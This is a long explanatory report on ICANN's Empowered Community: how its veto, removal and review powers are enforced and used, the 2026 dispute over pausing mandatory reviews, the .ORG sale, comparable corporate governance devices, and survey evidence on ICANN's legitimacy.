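Inspection is the only one of these powers that a constituency can use on its own. The working group considered it essential and wrote it into the Fundamental Bylaws because California law gives it to members but not to designators. The right covers ICANN's overall accounts but not the invoices behind them, and ICANN can refuse a request it considers commercially or politically motivated. An investigation can examine suspected misconduct in more depth, but the investigators report to the board, which may redact the published version of their report to protect legal privilege or confidentiality.

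### When the board refuses to comply

Suppose the Empowered Community notifies ICANN on 1 June that it has rejected the budget for the financial year beginning on 1 July, and the board starts spending under that budget anyway. After 30 days the bylaws treat the board as having refused to comply. Any constituency that supported the rejection can then request mediation.

The mediator must be a lawyer who understands contracts and the domain name system and has no business ties to either side. The community's representatives propose at least five candidates, the board's representatives choose one or ask for more names, and ICANN pays the mediator. Mediation has no fixed length, and either side can end it by declaring an impasse. If the representatives reach a settlement, the community has 80 days to challenge it before it counts as accepted under the bylaws.

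If mediation fails, the constituencies can bring a community claim under the Independent Review Process. They must first go through another round of petitions, public discussion and voting, which can take 72 days. Three arbitrators then hear the case. Each side chooses one, and those two choose the third. The arbitrators examine the facts afresh and decide whether ICANN broke its articles or bylaws.

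The rules make such claims easier for the Empowered Community to bring. An ordinary claimant has to show that the alleged breach directly harmed it, but the bylaws treat the Empowered Community as affected by everything ICANN's board and staff do. ICANN also pays all the costs of a community claim, including the community's lawyers and technical experts. The Empowered Community is not allowed to own property, so it could hardly bring a case without this funding.

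The arbitrators are supposed to rule within six months. If they find for the community, the board must comply within 30 days. If it refuses, the community can ask a court to enforce the ruling, which the bylaws are intended to let the court do without reconsidering the facts or the law. Under the much weaker rules before 2016, the board's own decision on how to respond to an arbitration ruling was final, according to the lawyers' *Comparison of Enforcement Mechanisms by Model*.

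In the budget example, a month of mediation would end around 1 August, the constituencies could file their claim in mid-October, and the arbitrators might rule in mid-April. The board's deadline would then fall in mid-May, six weeks before the financial year ended. The community could ask for a temporary order to halt the spending, but it would have to show, among other things, that waiting would cause harm that no later remedy could repair. For annual decisions, the process is more useful as a deterrent than as a way to reverse the board's decision.

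Disputes over who sits on the board take less time to resolve. If the board refuses to accept an appointment or removal, the community can go directly to court, because the statute gives it, as a designator, the right to appoint and remove directors. It may not need to sue, because each director it appoints signs an irrevocable letter of resignation before taking office. The letter takes effect automatically if the community later removes that director, which leaves the director very little ground for a challenge.

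This makes recall the last resort for enforcing every other power. If the directors defied both the community and the arbitrators, the constituencies could replace them and expect their successors to comply. The working group gave the nominating bodies up to 120 days to choose a permanent board, and an interim board with the same powers would serve until then. Except in emergencies, the interim board would have to consult the constituencies before major decisions. Fifteen vacancies at once would still seriously disrupt an organization that looks after the root zone, so directors might reasonably doubt that the constituencies would recall them over a single budget item.

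#### The arbitrators' late arrival

ICANN's bylaws call for a standing panel of at least seven legal experts, from which the parties to each case choose arbitrators, but ICANN was slow to set it up. In March 2018, ICANN's *Establishment of the Independent Review Process (IRP) Standing Panel Process* described a call for candidates as "nearly complete". It was February 2022 before ICANN announced the group that would help the constituencies propose names (ICANN, 2022). *ICANN picks its first ever Supreme Court* (Murphy, 2024) reports that the board approved twelve people in January 2024. ICANN published their names that September.

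ICANN named the panel's twelve members almost eight years after the new bylaws took effect and more than a decade after it first promised a panel, according to *ICANN names its Supreme Court judges* (Murphy, 2024). One member was African and the others were North American or European, although the bylaws call for reasonable efforts to achieve regional diversity. Until the panel was named, cases could proceed with arbitrators the parties chose from outside. But the losing side had no full panel to hear an appeal, and the community had to depend on ICANN's staff and board to finish building a system meant to restrain them.

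A ruling does not always give the winner what it wanted. Afilias, which competed for the right to run the .web domain, won a finding that ICANN had broken its bylaws by treating it unfairly. But the arbitrators sent the underlying decision back to ICANN's board, as the company's own announcement, Altanovo Domains' *Afilias Prevails in .WEB Arbitration*, acknowledges. CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* raises the general problem that domain applicants can win a case without getting the domain.

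Arbitrators can declare that ICANN broke its rules, but they may not replace the board's reasonable judgment with their own. This limit would matter a great deal to a constituency that wanted to make the board adopt a particular policy, but it matters less to the Empowered Community when it defends a veto. In that case the Community needs only a declaration that the budget or amendment is void.

### Directors who may not act as delegates

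Having their own people on the board helps constituencies avoid these disputes only up to a point, because directors must serve ICANN's interests even when the body that nominated them wants something else.

Suppose the registries in the GNSO, the constituency for generic domains, want ICANN to cut the fees they pay, but a director the GNSO nominated concludes that ICANN needs the money to keep its systems secure. That director must vote against the cut, even if every registry wants it. The GNSO can explain its case, but its nominee cannot promise it a vote in advance. BTW Media's *ICANN's Articles Without Members* makes the similar point that internet users cannot treat a director as a representative who answers to them at an election.

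A constituency with a seat on ICANN's board gets someone who knows its concerns and can raise them before the board decides, but that person is not guaranteed to support it when its interests conflict with ICANN's. This is a real loss for a group that wanted a seat mainly to protect its members.

The same duty protects groups with few seats. Individual users nominate one director out of sixteen. If the other fifteen acted as delegates for businesses, address registries and country domains, they could outvote users whenever those groups agreed to pass a cost on to them. Because all sixteen must consider ICANN's overall interests, and its bylaws commit it to benefiting the internet community as a whole, even the directors users did not choose owe them some consideration. The duty also makes it safer to show a nominee confidential information about a competitor of the body that nominated them.

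The separation is less complete in practice than on paper. A constituency can seek its nominee's removal for any reason, including an unwelcome vote, and can decline to nominate that person again after three years, so a director who wants to stay has a reason to listen carefully to it. Three-quarters of the directors can also vote to remove a colleague without cause, and the bylaws then require the Empowered Community to consent "without deliberation". The body that nominated the director may choose the replacement but cannot prevent the removal.

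Vetoes suit constituency interests better than board seats do. Under the bylaws, directors have a duty to serve ICANN, but constituencies voting in the Empowered Community do not. The working group expected those constituencies to consider the needs of ICANN's stakeholders when judging a budget. The GNSO can therefore oppose a fee as a constituency while the directors it nominated vote for it, without either breaking the rules.

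### Devices for a company with stockholders

A for-profit company cannot simply copy ICANN's bylaws. Stockholders can always amend a company's bylaws under Delaware law, so they could vote to remove an outsider's power if it appeared only in the bylaws. That power is safer in the charter, because changing the charter normally takes a board proposal and a stockholder vote, and the charter can also require the outsider's consent.

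| Device | What the outside body gets | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Special share class | The right to elect and remove some or all directors | The board and stockholders together, usually only with the class's consent |
| Golden share | A veto over decisions listed in the charter | The board and stockholders together, usually only with the holder's consent |
| Controlling nonprofit | Enough votes to choose the company's board | The nonprofit's directors, subject to charity law |
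| Contract | Whatever rights the company has promised | Both parties by agreement, or the company alone if it accepts the cost of a breach |

#### Special share classes

A special class of stock that elects directors is the nearest equivalent to ICANN's designator, and Anthropic created one for an outside trust. Delaware law gives the class a separate vote on any charter amendment that would damage its special rights, so the other stockholders cannot use an amendment to abolish the class without its holders' consent.

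A merger can eliminate a company's old shares along with the rights attached to them, so it may offer an indirect way to remove an outside body's authority. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court held that preferred stockholders could vote on a merger that would have eliminated their shares, because the charter gave them a vote on harmful changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In an earlier case, stockholders whose charter lacked those words had no such vote. An outside body that controls a board through its shares could therefore lose that control in a merger if the charter lacks those words.

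The charter also has to fix the size of the board or the class's share of it. Otherwise the board could grow, and a class that elects three of five directors could end up electing three of nine. Directors elected by the class still owe their duties to the company, as ICANN's directors owe theirs to ICANN.

#### Golden shares

A golden share is a single share whose holder can veto particular decisions, such as a sale of the company. Governments have often kept one when they privatized an industry. The US government received one in 2025 when Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, and can use it to block decisions such as moving U.S. Steel's headquarters out of Pittsburgh.

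The holder of a veto generally owes the company no fiduciary duty when using it, unless the holder's rights amount to control of the company. An outside body that represents workers or users can therefore put their interests first. However, the veto covers only the decisions listed in the charter. A veto over selling the company does not cover a license that gives a competitor the same technology, unless the charter also lists such licenses.

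#### Controlling nonprofits

A nonprofit that holds most of a company's votes can replace the company's directors and block most charter amendments. The nonprofit's directors could give up that control by selling shares or letting the company issue new ones to others. But charity law requires them to serve the nonprofit's stated purpose, and a state attorney general can intervene if they misuse its assets.

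Under this arrangement, outside groups' authority over the company depends on who chooses the nonprofit's directors. If those directors choose their own successors, workers and users have no more power over them than over an ordinary board. The nonprofit could instead follow ICANN and let constituencies appoint its directors through a designator. Those constituencies would then influence the company through two boards, the nonprofit's and the company's, but could not instruct either.

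#### Contracts

A company can also sign a contract that requires it to get an outside body's approval before taking certain steps. The US government's authority over the root zone was based on a contract and lasted only until that contract ended.

Delaware law limits how much a board can promise in this way. In 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down an agreement that required a company to get its founder's approval for a wide range of decisions, ruling that such restrictions belonged in the charter. The legislature responded the same year by allowing companies to make these agreements with current or prospective stockholders. The agreement can give someone else the right of approval, but the new provision still requires the contract to be with a stockholder. A users' association that owns no shares could not rely on the provision and might need to buy a share.

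Courts may also award damages for a breach instead of ordering the company to obey. A company that expects a product to earn billions may prefer to release it without approval and pay the damages, especially since an outside body that has lost no money may find it hard to prove damages. Members of the public could not sue unless the contract gave them that right.

#### Standing to sue

An outside group usually has a better route to court if it holds shares. If holders of a special class of shares elect a director and the company refuses to seat that person, they can ask the Court of Chancery for an expedited ruling on who belongs on the board. The holder of a golden share can seek an order against a decision it has vetoed.

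An outside body with formal authority over a public benefit corporation could not necessarily enforce the corporation's duty to balance profit with other interests. Delaware reserves lawsuits over that duty for stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. An outside body with one golden share could stop the sale of the company, but could not sue the directors for ignoring the people its work affects.

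## How ICANN's Empowered Community uses its powers, and what it has done with them

The Empowered Community can use most of its powers only when several of its five members agree within a fixed time. Annex D of ICANN's bylaws sets the deadlines and the number of votes required. To block a board decision, one of the members has to start the process, which takes about 70 days. If the board needs the community's approval, the process starts as soon as the board gives notice.

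### Blocking a decision, step by step

The steps are the same for everything the community can reject, from budgets to governance changes at ICANN's affiliate PTI.

1. Notice (day 0). ICANN's secretary sends the board's decision to the five members and to the Empowered Community Administration, a group of five representatives, one from each member, who handle the paperwork and decide nothing themselves.
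2. Petition (days 1 to 21). Any individual may ask one of the five members to petition against the decision, subject to that member's own rules. If no member has accepted a petition by day 21, the process ends.
3. Second supporter (days 22 to 28). The petitioning member has seven days to win the support of at least one other member. If it fails, the process ends.
4. Community forum (days 29 to 49). ICANN holds a public discussion, online or at one of its meetings, which directors and staff should attend. Nobody votes at the forum, but the petitioner and its supporters can withdraw the petition if they are satisfied with what they hear.
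5. Decision (days 50 to 70). Each member supports the rejection, objects to it or abstains. The Empowered Community Administration certifies the result within 24 hours.

The forum can usually wait for ICANN's next public meeting, which makes the process longer, but a forum on a budget has to take place within the 21 days. A budget dispute can still run past the start of the financial year. In 2026 the board gave notice of its budgets on 11 May, so a full rejection process would have ended on 20 July, 19 days into the new financial year, and ICANN would have needed its caretaker budget in the meantime. A petition against a budget or plan must also be based on a significant issue that somebody raised during the public comment period.

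In practice, the members have less time than this, because each has to consult its own people. In 2026 the ccNSO, which represents country domains, took petitions from its community only until 21 May, eleven days before the official deadline. In the final stage, the ccNSO's council has to decide by the fourteenth day so that its members have a week to veto the decision, according to a chart in ICANN's *Rejection Actions*.

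The rules are also easy to get wrong. The ccNSO's *Standard Bylaws Amendment to Article 27 of the ICANN Bylaws* (2026), a notice to country-domain managers, applied the condition about public comments to a bylaw amendment, although Annex D imposes it only on petitions about budgets and plans. The notice also said the approved text was identical to the text posted for comment, but the board's papers list several revisions.

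Approval is simpler because nobody has to petition or find a second supporter. ICANN holds a forum within 30 days of the notice, or at its next public meeting, and the members then have 21 days to respond.

### How many members must agree

| Decision | Needed to reach a forum | Needed to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a change to the Fundamental Bylaws or articles, or a sale of ICANN's assets | The board's notice | 3 supporters, at most 1 objector |
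| Reject a change to the Standard Bylaws | A petitioner and 1 more supporter | 3 supporters, at most 1 objector |
| Reject a budget, a plan, a PTI governance change or a board decision on a PTI review | A petitioner and 1 more supporter | 4 supporters, at most 1 objector |
| Remove a director whom the Nominating Committee chose | A petitioner and 1 more supporter | 3 supporters, at most 1 objector |
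| Remove a director whom a constituency nominated | A petition that this constituency accepts | A three-quarters majority within that constituency |
| Recall the whole board except the president | A petitioner and 2 more supporters | 4 supporters, at most 1 objector |
| Begin an Independent Review Process | A petitioner and 1 more supporter | 3 supporters, at most 1 objector |

When a bylaw change comes solely from one constituency's formal policy process, the community can approve or reject it only if that constituency supports the decision.

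Three of the Empowered Community's five members must agree to remove a director chosen by the Nominating Committee, which fills eight seats. For the other seven directors, only the constituency that nominated the director decides, so individual users could remove their one director even if every other member wanted that person to stay. Either way, the member that receives the petition must first invite the director and the board's chair to discuss it with the petitioner. A director who survives a removal attempt that reached a forum cannot face another during the same term.

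Recalling the whole board has stricter requirements. The petitioner needs two more supporters within seven days instead of one, and the forum must include at least one face-to-face meeting, which the full board is expected to attend.

The GAC, the governments' committee, advises the board on public policy. When its consensus advice was a material factor in a board decision, the GAC cannot vote on a challenge to how the board carried out that advice. Otherwise, it could use its vote to protect board decisions that followed its own advice. With the GAC excluded, decisions that would normally need four supporters need three of the remaining four. For a recall, the GAC is excluded only if arbitrators have already found that the board broke ICANN's articles or bylaws in carrying out the advice.

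#### The arithmetic of five votes

Each of the five members can support, object or abstain, so a final vote has 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations. The table shows how many of these pass under each rule.

| Supporters | Combinations | Pass with 3 supporters and at most 1 objector | Pass with 4 supporters and at most 1 objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
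| 2 or fewer | 192 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 243 | 41 | 11 |

In the row for three supporters, there are ten ways to choose which three members support a proposal. Each of the other two can abstain or object, and the proposal fails only if both object. That leaves three passing outcomes for each choice of supporters, or 10 × 3 = 30 passing combinations. With four supporters, only one member is left to object, so the limit on objectors never matters.

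The rule of three therefore passes 41 combinations (17%) and the rule of four passes 11 (5%). The combinations are not equally likely, so these percentages are not the chances of success. A routine amendment that nobody dislikes will almost always get three supporters, while a petition to recall the board might get none. If each member independently had a 60% chance of supporting a proposal, a 30% chance of abstaining and a 10% chance of objecting, the proposal would pass about 66% of the time under the rule of three and 34% under the rule of four. If the chance of support were 20% and the chance of abstaining 70%, the figures would fall to about 6% and 0.7%. In reality the members talk to each other, so their votes are not independent.

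Members can defeat a petition by abstaining, without opposing it or giving a reason. A member that misses the deadline counts as abstaining, even if it answers later. If two members abstain, the other three cannot reject a budget or recall the board, even if they are unanimous. If three abstain, no joint vote in the table can succeed.

### The dispute over ICANN's mandatory reviews

The ALAC, which acts for individual internet users, has tried twice to use the community's powers to defend the Specific Reviews, in which community teams examine how ICANN is doing its job. The bylaws require three of these reviews every five years, covering ICANN's accountability and transparency, the security and stability of the domain name system, and the directory of who holds each domain name. A fourth, on competition and consumer trust, follows each expansion in the number of top-level domains.

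According to ICANN's *Repurposing of SFICR and Investment Policy Update* (2026, the first of the papers bundled for the board's May 2026 meeting), ICANN should have begun its fourth accountability review in 2023. In April 2024 the board postponed that review for up to twelve months. In May 2025 it postponed the review again, without an end date, until the community had discussed what the reviews were for. The security and directory reviews also had to wait, because the previous accountability review had recommended that the next one consider their future.

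The board explained the delay in ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2025). Several overlapping review projects were confusing volunteers and using up their time, and ICANN had not finished carrying out seven recommendations from the previous accountability review. The community was also divided, with the ccNSO and the companies that run generic domains wanting to reconsider the purpose of reviews and the ALAC wanting the work to continue. The board acknowledged that the delay was a "continued variance from the Bylaws' mandated timing" but thought that starting another review would make the overlap worse.

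#### The 2025 petition

In June 2025 the ALAC asked the Empowered Community to file a reconsideration request calling on ICANN to reinstate the accountability review. Such a petition needs support from at least one other member within 21 days. A year later, the committee complained in its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) that the other members had "summarily dismissed" the petition without explanation.

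That is the losing side's account, and the other members' views were partly known. The ccNSO had told the board in April 2025 that it wanted to rethink the reviews, so it had little reason to support restarting one of them two months later. A successful petition would also have achieved little by itself, since a reconsideration request only makes the board look at its decision again.

#### The proposal to pause the reviews

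By 2026 ICANN had been out of compliance with its own bylaws for years because required reviews were overdue. The board proposed a temporary article that would suspend the duty to hold the reviews, instead of starting them. The pause would last 12 months, extendable to 24. If the community had not agreed on a new system by the end of the pause, ICANN would have to start an accountability review within 90 days, and the other reviews would follow.

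ICANN invited comments from 11 February to 13 April. ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) lists submissions from five groups within ICANN and eight individuals. Most supported the pause, including the registries, the registrars and the committee that advises on the root servers. The noncommercial users also supported it, but only as a limited measure while the community finished its work, and they did not want it to become a normal way to suspend accountability obligations. The ALAC asked for several changes, including counting the pause from September 2025, when the board had approved the charter of the group discussing reform, and requiring consensus instead of a majority for any extension at the community's request.

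The board approved a revised text on 3 May. According to the papers prepared for that meeting, parts of the community had themselves asked for an amendment to deal with the breach, and the five-year schedule had overloaded volunteers and left too little time to carry out one team's recommendations before the next team began. The papers also point out that the amendment kept the original duty in the bylaws and set a timetable for returning to it if the reform talks failed.

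#### The ALAC's case against it

The ALAC petitioned against the amendment on several grounds.

Its first concern was the length of the gap between reviews. With a 24-month pause and 90 days to restart, the next accountability review might not begin for 27 months. If it took a year, its recommendations would arrive in September 2029 at the earliest, more than nine years after the previous team reported in May 2020. The gap would be at least nine years for the security review and well over a decade for the directory review.

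The ALAC also objected that the board was changing the rule after breaking it, which the ALAC thought would weaken confidence that ICANN's other accountability commitments would last. The board's papers describe ICANN as out of compliance, which supports the claim that the rule had been broken. Supporters of the pause could reply that a rule with an end date was better than more of the open-ended postponement that ICANN had in practice.

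Another complaint was that ICANN still had not properly carried out recommendations the board had approved, including some from a review completed in 2018. Postponing the accountability review would also delay examining that failure. The ALAC added that ICANN was giving priority to its next round of new top-level domains, which it expected to bring in substantial revenue.

Finally, the ALAC argued that the board had paid little attention to its comments and adopted few, if any, of its proposals. This complaint is less convincing. The ALAC had considered one of the grounds for extending the pause redundant, and the board removed it. The board also gave the accountability review more influence over whether the other two reviews went ahead, which was close to the ALAC's position. It refused to backdate the pause or require consensus, noting that no other commenter had asked for either change.

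#### Seven days to find a second supporter

ICANN sent notice of the amendment on 11 May. Staff first gave 31 May as the deadline for petitions, then extended it to 1 June, the day the ALAC filed its petition. These dates come from a series of staff emails, the last of which is *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period* (Wheeler, 2026).

It now had until the end of 8 June to get support from one of the other four members. The ASO (2026), which represents the regional address registries, asked its five regional communities whether it should support the petition. None sent input in favor, so it declined. The ccNSO's council also declined after considering comments from country-domain managers, according to BTW Media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member*. The GNSO and the GAC sent no notice of support.

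The process therefore ended automatically, without a forum or a vote. The community's representatives certified the result on 9 June in the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026). ICANN's staff had drafted the notice and planned to send it that evening unless a representative objected.

If one other member had backed the ALAC by 8 June, ICANN would have had to hold a forum by 29 June, and the members would have had until 20 July to vote. To win the vote, the ALAC would still have needed a third supporter and no more than one objector. Whatever the result, directors would have been expected to defend the pause in public and answer the ALAC's questions.

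The ASO treated a lack of input from its communities as a reason not to support the petition. As a result, people who had no opinion, or had not seen the message in time, had the same effect as opponents.

### Approvals that went through

The two changes to the Fundamental Bylaws that the board approved at the same meeting went through much more easily. One amended Article 17, on the committee that monitors PTI's technical work. It allowed the committee's members to have alternates and moved reviews of the committee's effectiveness from every three years to every five. The other amended Article 18, on the wider reviews of how PTI performs its work on domain names. These are still due every five years, but the five years now run from the previous review team's final report instead of from the day that team first convened. The next review is therefore due by September 2030 instead of September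 2028.

Both changes, like the pause, reduced how often the community examines ICANN's work. But these changes, unlike the pause, came from the community's own review teams and had drawn no public comments that required a change to the text. Nobody objected at the forum in Seville on 11 June, which ICANN transcribed. Two community members praised the process, and one of them asked whether alternates might rotate too often.

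The ASO, the ALAC, the ccNSO and the GNSO approved the changes. The ICANN Empowered Community's certificate of 3 July does not list the GAC among them, but three supporters were enough. The ASO supported the changes after finding that they would not affect the operation of the address system, according to CADE's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews* (2026). The process took 53 days from notice to certificate.

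In January 2025 the ICANN Empowered Community also certified changes to the bylaws on reconsideration and independent review, with the support of four members, all but the ASO. The community held its first forum in June 2017, on a proposal to move reconsideration requests from one board committee to a new one. Digital Watch's *Empowered community's cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments* (2017) reports that the GNSO was still working out how to choose its representative and make decisions, and that the GAC found the timeline difficult. The ALAC wanted more detail about the new committee.

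In all these cases the board wanted the change, and the community agreed. The cases show that five very different bodies can complete a formal vote on time, and that one body can miss the vote without holding up the others. They are weaker evidence that the community can restrain the board, because no member was trying to.

### The attempted sale of .ORG

The biggest public fight over ICANN since 2016 was about a decision that the Empowered Community had no power to approve or reject. In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit, agreed to sell the Public Interest Registry, which runs the .org domain, to the private equity firm Ethos Capital for $1.135 billion. About ten million names ended in .org, many of them owned by charities and other nonprofits. Opponents feared that the new owner would raise prices or give in more easily to demands to take down a critic's website. Earlier that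 year ICANN had removed the cap on price increases when it renewed the registry's contract, although the great majority of public comments opposed this.

ICANN's board could stop the sale of the Public Interest Registry because the registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. The Empowered Community could not stop it, because it can approve or reject only what the bylaws list. A sale of all or nearly all of ICANN's assets needs its approval, but the registry did not belong to ICANN. The Community can also reject budgets, plans and bylaw changes, but not decisions about registry contracts, so it could not block the removal of the price cap either.

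The members had some ways to challenge the sale, though none was a direct veto. They could have asked the board to reconsider its decision, begun an Independent Review Process if they believed the board had broken the bylaws, or removed directors who voted for the sale. A constituency could act alone to remove a director it had nominated, but the other steps needed the agreement of several members.

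The ASO asked to inspect ICANN's records about the sale, which it could do without the other members' support. But the right of inspection covers only accounts and minutes. At best it could help the ASO learn how the directors were handling the matter, and it could not delay their decision.

Xavier Becerra, then California's attorney general, had more influence. His office supervises the state's nonprofits, including ICANN. He asked ICANN for documents in January 2020, and on 15 April he urged it to reject the sale, citing the debt it would place on the registry and the lack of transparency about Ethos Capital. He warned that his office would take whatever action it considered necessary.

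On 30 April ICANN's board refused consent. It objected to replacing a nonprofit with a company that would have to serve its investors, to $360 million in new debt, and to the lack of a meaningful plan to protect .org users.

It is hard to know how much the attorney general's letter contributed. Nonprofits, internet users and members of Congress had been campaigning against the sale for months, and the board had its own doubts about the buyer's finances. The directors also knew that the community could remove them, which may have made them more careful. But opponents of the sale could not rely on a formal vote by the Empowered Community, and the attorney general, who put the most direct legal pressure on ICANN, did not belong to it. The designers of the 2016 reform had listed the decisions they thought most important, but their list did not cover the sale, which mattered a great deal to .org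 users three years later.

### Removed directors and rejected budgets

As far as the public record shows, the Empowered Community has never removed a director, recalled the board or rejected a budget. ICANN must publish every removal petition, every notice that a member has accepted a petition against a budget, and every certificate of the outcome, so a successful attempt would be easy to find.

There is fairly direct evidence about budget petitions for some years. An early ICANN register marks the petition stage "not applicable" for the main budget, the IANA budget and the updated operating plan of June 2017. In 2026, Wheeler confirmed that no member had petitioned against either of the new budgets or the five-year operating and financial plan.

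Directors have left the board in other ways. ICANN's *Secretary's Notice* (2026) announced the most recent vacancy, which arose when Alan Barrett, an ASO nominee, died in May 2026. The ASO chose Oscar Robles to serve the rest of Barrett's term. In August, the community's representatives formally appointed him through the Empowered Community Administration's *Address Supporting Organization (ASO) Address Council Selected Nominee to ICANN Board* (2026), a routine use of the power of appointment.

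In 2025 the Nominating Committee declined to keep the board's vice-chair. According to Domain Incite, a trade news site, the board's chair publicly criticized the committee for in effect firing her deputy. A constituency or committee that is unhappy with a director can wait for the term to end and choose somebody else, without a public accusation, a forum or a three-quarters majority. The lack of removals is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that directors have nothing to fear from the bodies that select them.

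### Do the powers deter, or are they too hard to use?

A power may be working well even if nobody uses it. If the board knows that the community can reject a budget, it has a reason to find out what the members want before it votes, and the community may then have no reason to reject the result. The same could be true of the power to recall the board, whose designers hoped the community would never need it. BC (2024), the constituency of business users, wrote that the Empowered Community had "proven to work when tested."

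Some of the board's behavior fits this view. In 2026, after public comment, it changed the pause to require a rationale for any extension and to make each review wait until the previous one had finished. It sent the changes to Articles 17 and 18 to the community only after the comments had shown support. But ICANN was asking for public comments long before the Empowered Community existed, and a board may listen to commenters for reasons other than fear of a veto. A case in which directors dropped a plan because they expected to lose a vote would be better evidence that the powers deter, but the episodes described here do not include one.

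Alternatively, the powers may be too hard to use. A petitioner has seven days to persuade a body that may need to consult volunteers on five continents. It then needs the support of two or three bodies, depending on the decision, which have different interests and little reason to spend time on each other's problems. At the forum in Seville, Avri Doria, who works on the reform of ICANN's reviews, said she had taken part in "several unsuccessful appeals" to the Empowered Community but was still glad the mechanism existed. BTW Media attributes the ALAC's defeat to the requirement to form a coalition, not to any judgment on the merits by the board, ICANN's lawyers or an outside tribunal.

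The 2026 petition is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. The registries, registrars and noncommercial users, all part of the GNSO, had supported the pause during the comment period. The ccNSO had been asking since 2025 for the reviews to be re-examined. With another month, the ALAC might have persuaded one of them to support a forum, but it would still have been asking them to reject something most of them wanted. The requirement for a second supporter is supposed to stop petitions like that, because otherwise any of the five members could delay the board's decisions for weeks on its own.

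The dispute shows that a duty in the bylaws can go unenforced for a long time if most members do not mind. ICANN missed a mandatory review in 2023 and had still not held it three years later. The possibility of a recall or an arbitration claim did not make the board comply, probably because the directors could see that only one member was prepared to object formally. Individual users, who are represented by one of the five members, cannot count on these powers when the businesses and technical bodies are content.

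Since 2016 the Empowered Community has not faced the more important test, a decision within its powers that most of its members strongly opposed. The price cap and the sale of .org met widespread opposition but were outside its powers. The pause was within them but had broad support. If the board adopted a budget that four of the five members disliked, they would have enough votes to reject it, and they could probably meet the 70-day timetable because they would already have raised their objections during the comment period. An unexpected decision would be harder to deal with, since each member would have to consult its community from the beginning.

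ICANN could make the powers easier to use, but no easier to abuse, by letting a single member require a community forum while keeping the present number of votes for the final decision. Under that rule, the ALAC could have questioned the directors in public about the overdue reviews, and the other members would have had three more weeks to hear the answers before deciding whether to support it. The drawbacks would be more meetings and delays to some amendments that most of the community wanted.

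## Whether outside seats make decisions more legitimate

In the policy statement that led to ICANN, the US government expected ICANN's board to gain legitimacy from the participation of key stakeholders. This could be a prediction that if people's representatives take part, they will believe ICANN has a right to make decisions, which researchers can test with surveys and experiments. It could also be a moral claim that participation actually gives ICANN that right. Researchers call the belief sociological legitimacy and the justified right normative legitimacy. A body can have either without the other. People may trust a ruler who has deceived them, and ICANN may be entitled to manage the root zone even though most internet users have never heard of it.

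### Three sources of legitimacy

A body can gain legitimacy from who takes part in its decisions, how it makes them and how good the results are. Political scientists often call these input, throughput and output legitimacy.

Researchers measure participation by counting seats, votes and attendance, and by asking people which groups have the most influence. They judge procedure by checking whether the body publishes its reasons, follows its own rules and hears appeals, or by asking people how satisfied they are with its accountability. The relevant results depend on the body's job. For ICANN, the main result is that domain names keep working.

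Survey researchers usually measure belief in an organization's right to decide by asking people how much confidence they have in it. They avoid asking about particular decisions, because people who think a body is legitimate should accept its authority even when a decision goes against them. A registrar can dislike a fee and still accept ICANN's right to set it. But confidence is an imperfect measure, because someone may be confident that ICANN will keep the domain name system running and still think somebody else should be in charge.

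No survey can measure normative legitimacy. Someone has to propose a standard, such as an equal say for everyone affected, defend it, and then judge the organization against it.

### What ICANN's participants think of it

The best evidence on whether people believe ICANN is legitimate comes from interviews that two political scientists organized after its 2016 reform. *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (Jongen and Scholte, 2021) reports on 529 people interviewed between October 2018 and July 2019, who rated their confidence in ICANN from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high).

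| Group | People interviewed | Response rate | Average confidence (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN staff | 132 | 72.5% | 3.11 |
| ICANN board | 30 | 100% | 3.00 |
| Community participants | 305 | 41.2% | 2.45 |
| Informed outsiders | 62 | 34.4% | 2.18 |

The informed outsiders work on internet governance but do not take part in ICANN. Confidence was lower among people further from the center of the organization, and most of these differences are too large to be explained by chance.

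Among the participants, confidence in ICANN varied little between sectors. Academics gave it 2.79, government participants 2.58, the domain name industry 2.45, the technical community 2.42, and both civil society and other businesses 2.39. If seats produced confidence, governments should have reported low confidence, because they nominate no voting director, and the domain name industry should have reported high confidence. Because the differences between sectors are not statistically reliable, the safest conclusion is that a group's formal share of power does not predict its confidence.

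Regional differences were somewhat larger. Participants from East, Southeast and South Asia averaged 2.83, those from sub-Saharan Africa 2.72 and those from Latin America and the Caribbean 2.69, all above North America (2.51) and Europe (2.42). Russia and Central Asia had the lowest average, 2.05, though the sample was small. Europeans and North Americans dominate ICANN's meetings, so again the more influential groups were not more confident. Jongen and Scholte suggest that ICANN's spending on participants from underrepresented regions may explain the pattern.

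A parallel survey asked 860 political and social leaders in six countries and in international organizations how much confidence they had in ICANN and thirteen other global institutions. About half said they did not know or gave no answer about ICANN. The rest gave it an average of 1.70 on a scale from 0 to 3. It ranked fifth, just behind the United Nations and ahead of the World Bank and the Forest Stewardship Council. American leaders averaged 1.93 and Russian leaders 1.91, while leaders in South Africa (1.29) and the Philippines (1.27) had much less confidence. Among sectors, civil society leaders had the least confidence, at 1.47.

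#### Why participants trust ICANN

A second article, *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (Jongen and Scholte, 2022), analyzes the 467 interviews with ICANN's board, staff and community to identify what correlates with confidence in ICANN. Most interviewees thought that influence was unequal. On a scale from 0 (no inequality) to 3, they rated the advantage of fluent English speakers at 2.21 and that of richer countries at 2.18. Many considered these inequalities a problem for ICANN.

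Perceived inequality of language, age, gender or race nonetheless had no reliable association with confidence. Only the perceived gap between richer and poorer countries did, and each extra point on that measure went with 37% lower odds of being in a higher confidence category. Satisfaction with ICANN's accountability had a much stronger association in the other direction, with each step multiplying the odds by about 3.6. For someone with an even chance of reporting higher confidence, one more step of satisfaction would correspond to a chance of about 78%. For satisfaction with how ICANN promotes the internet's technical stability, the multiplier was about 1.8.

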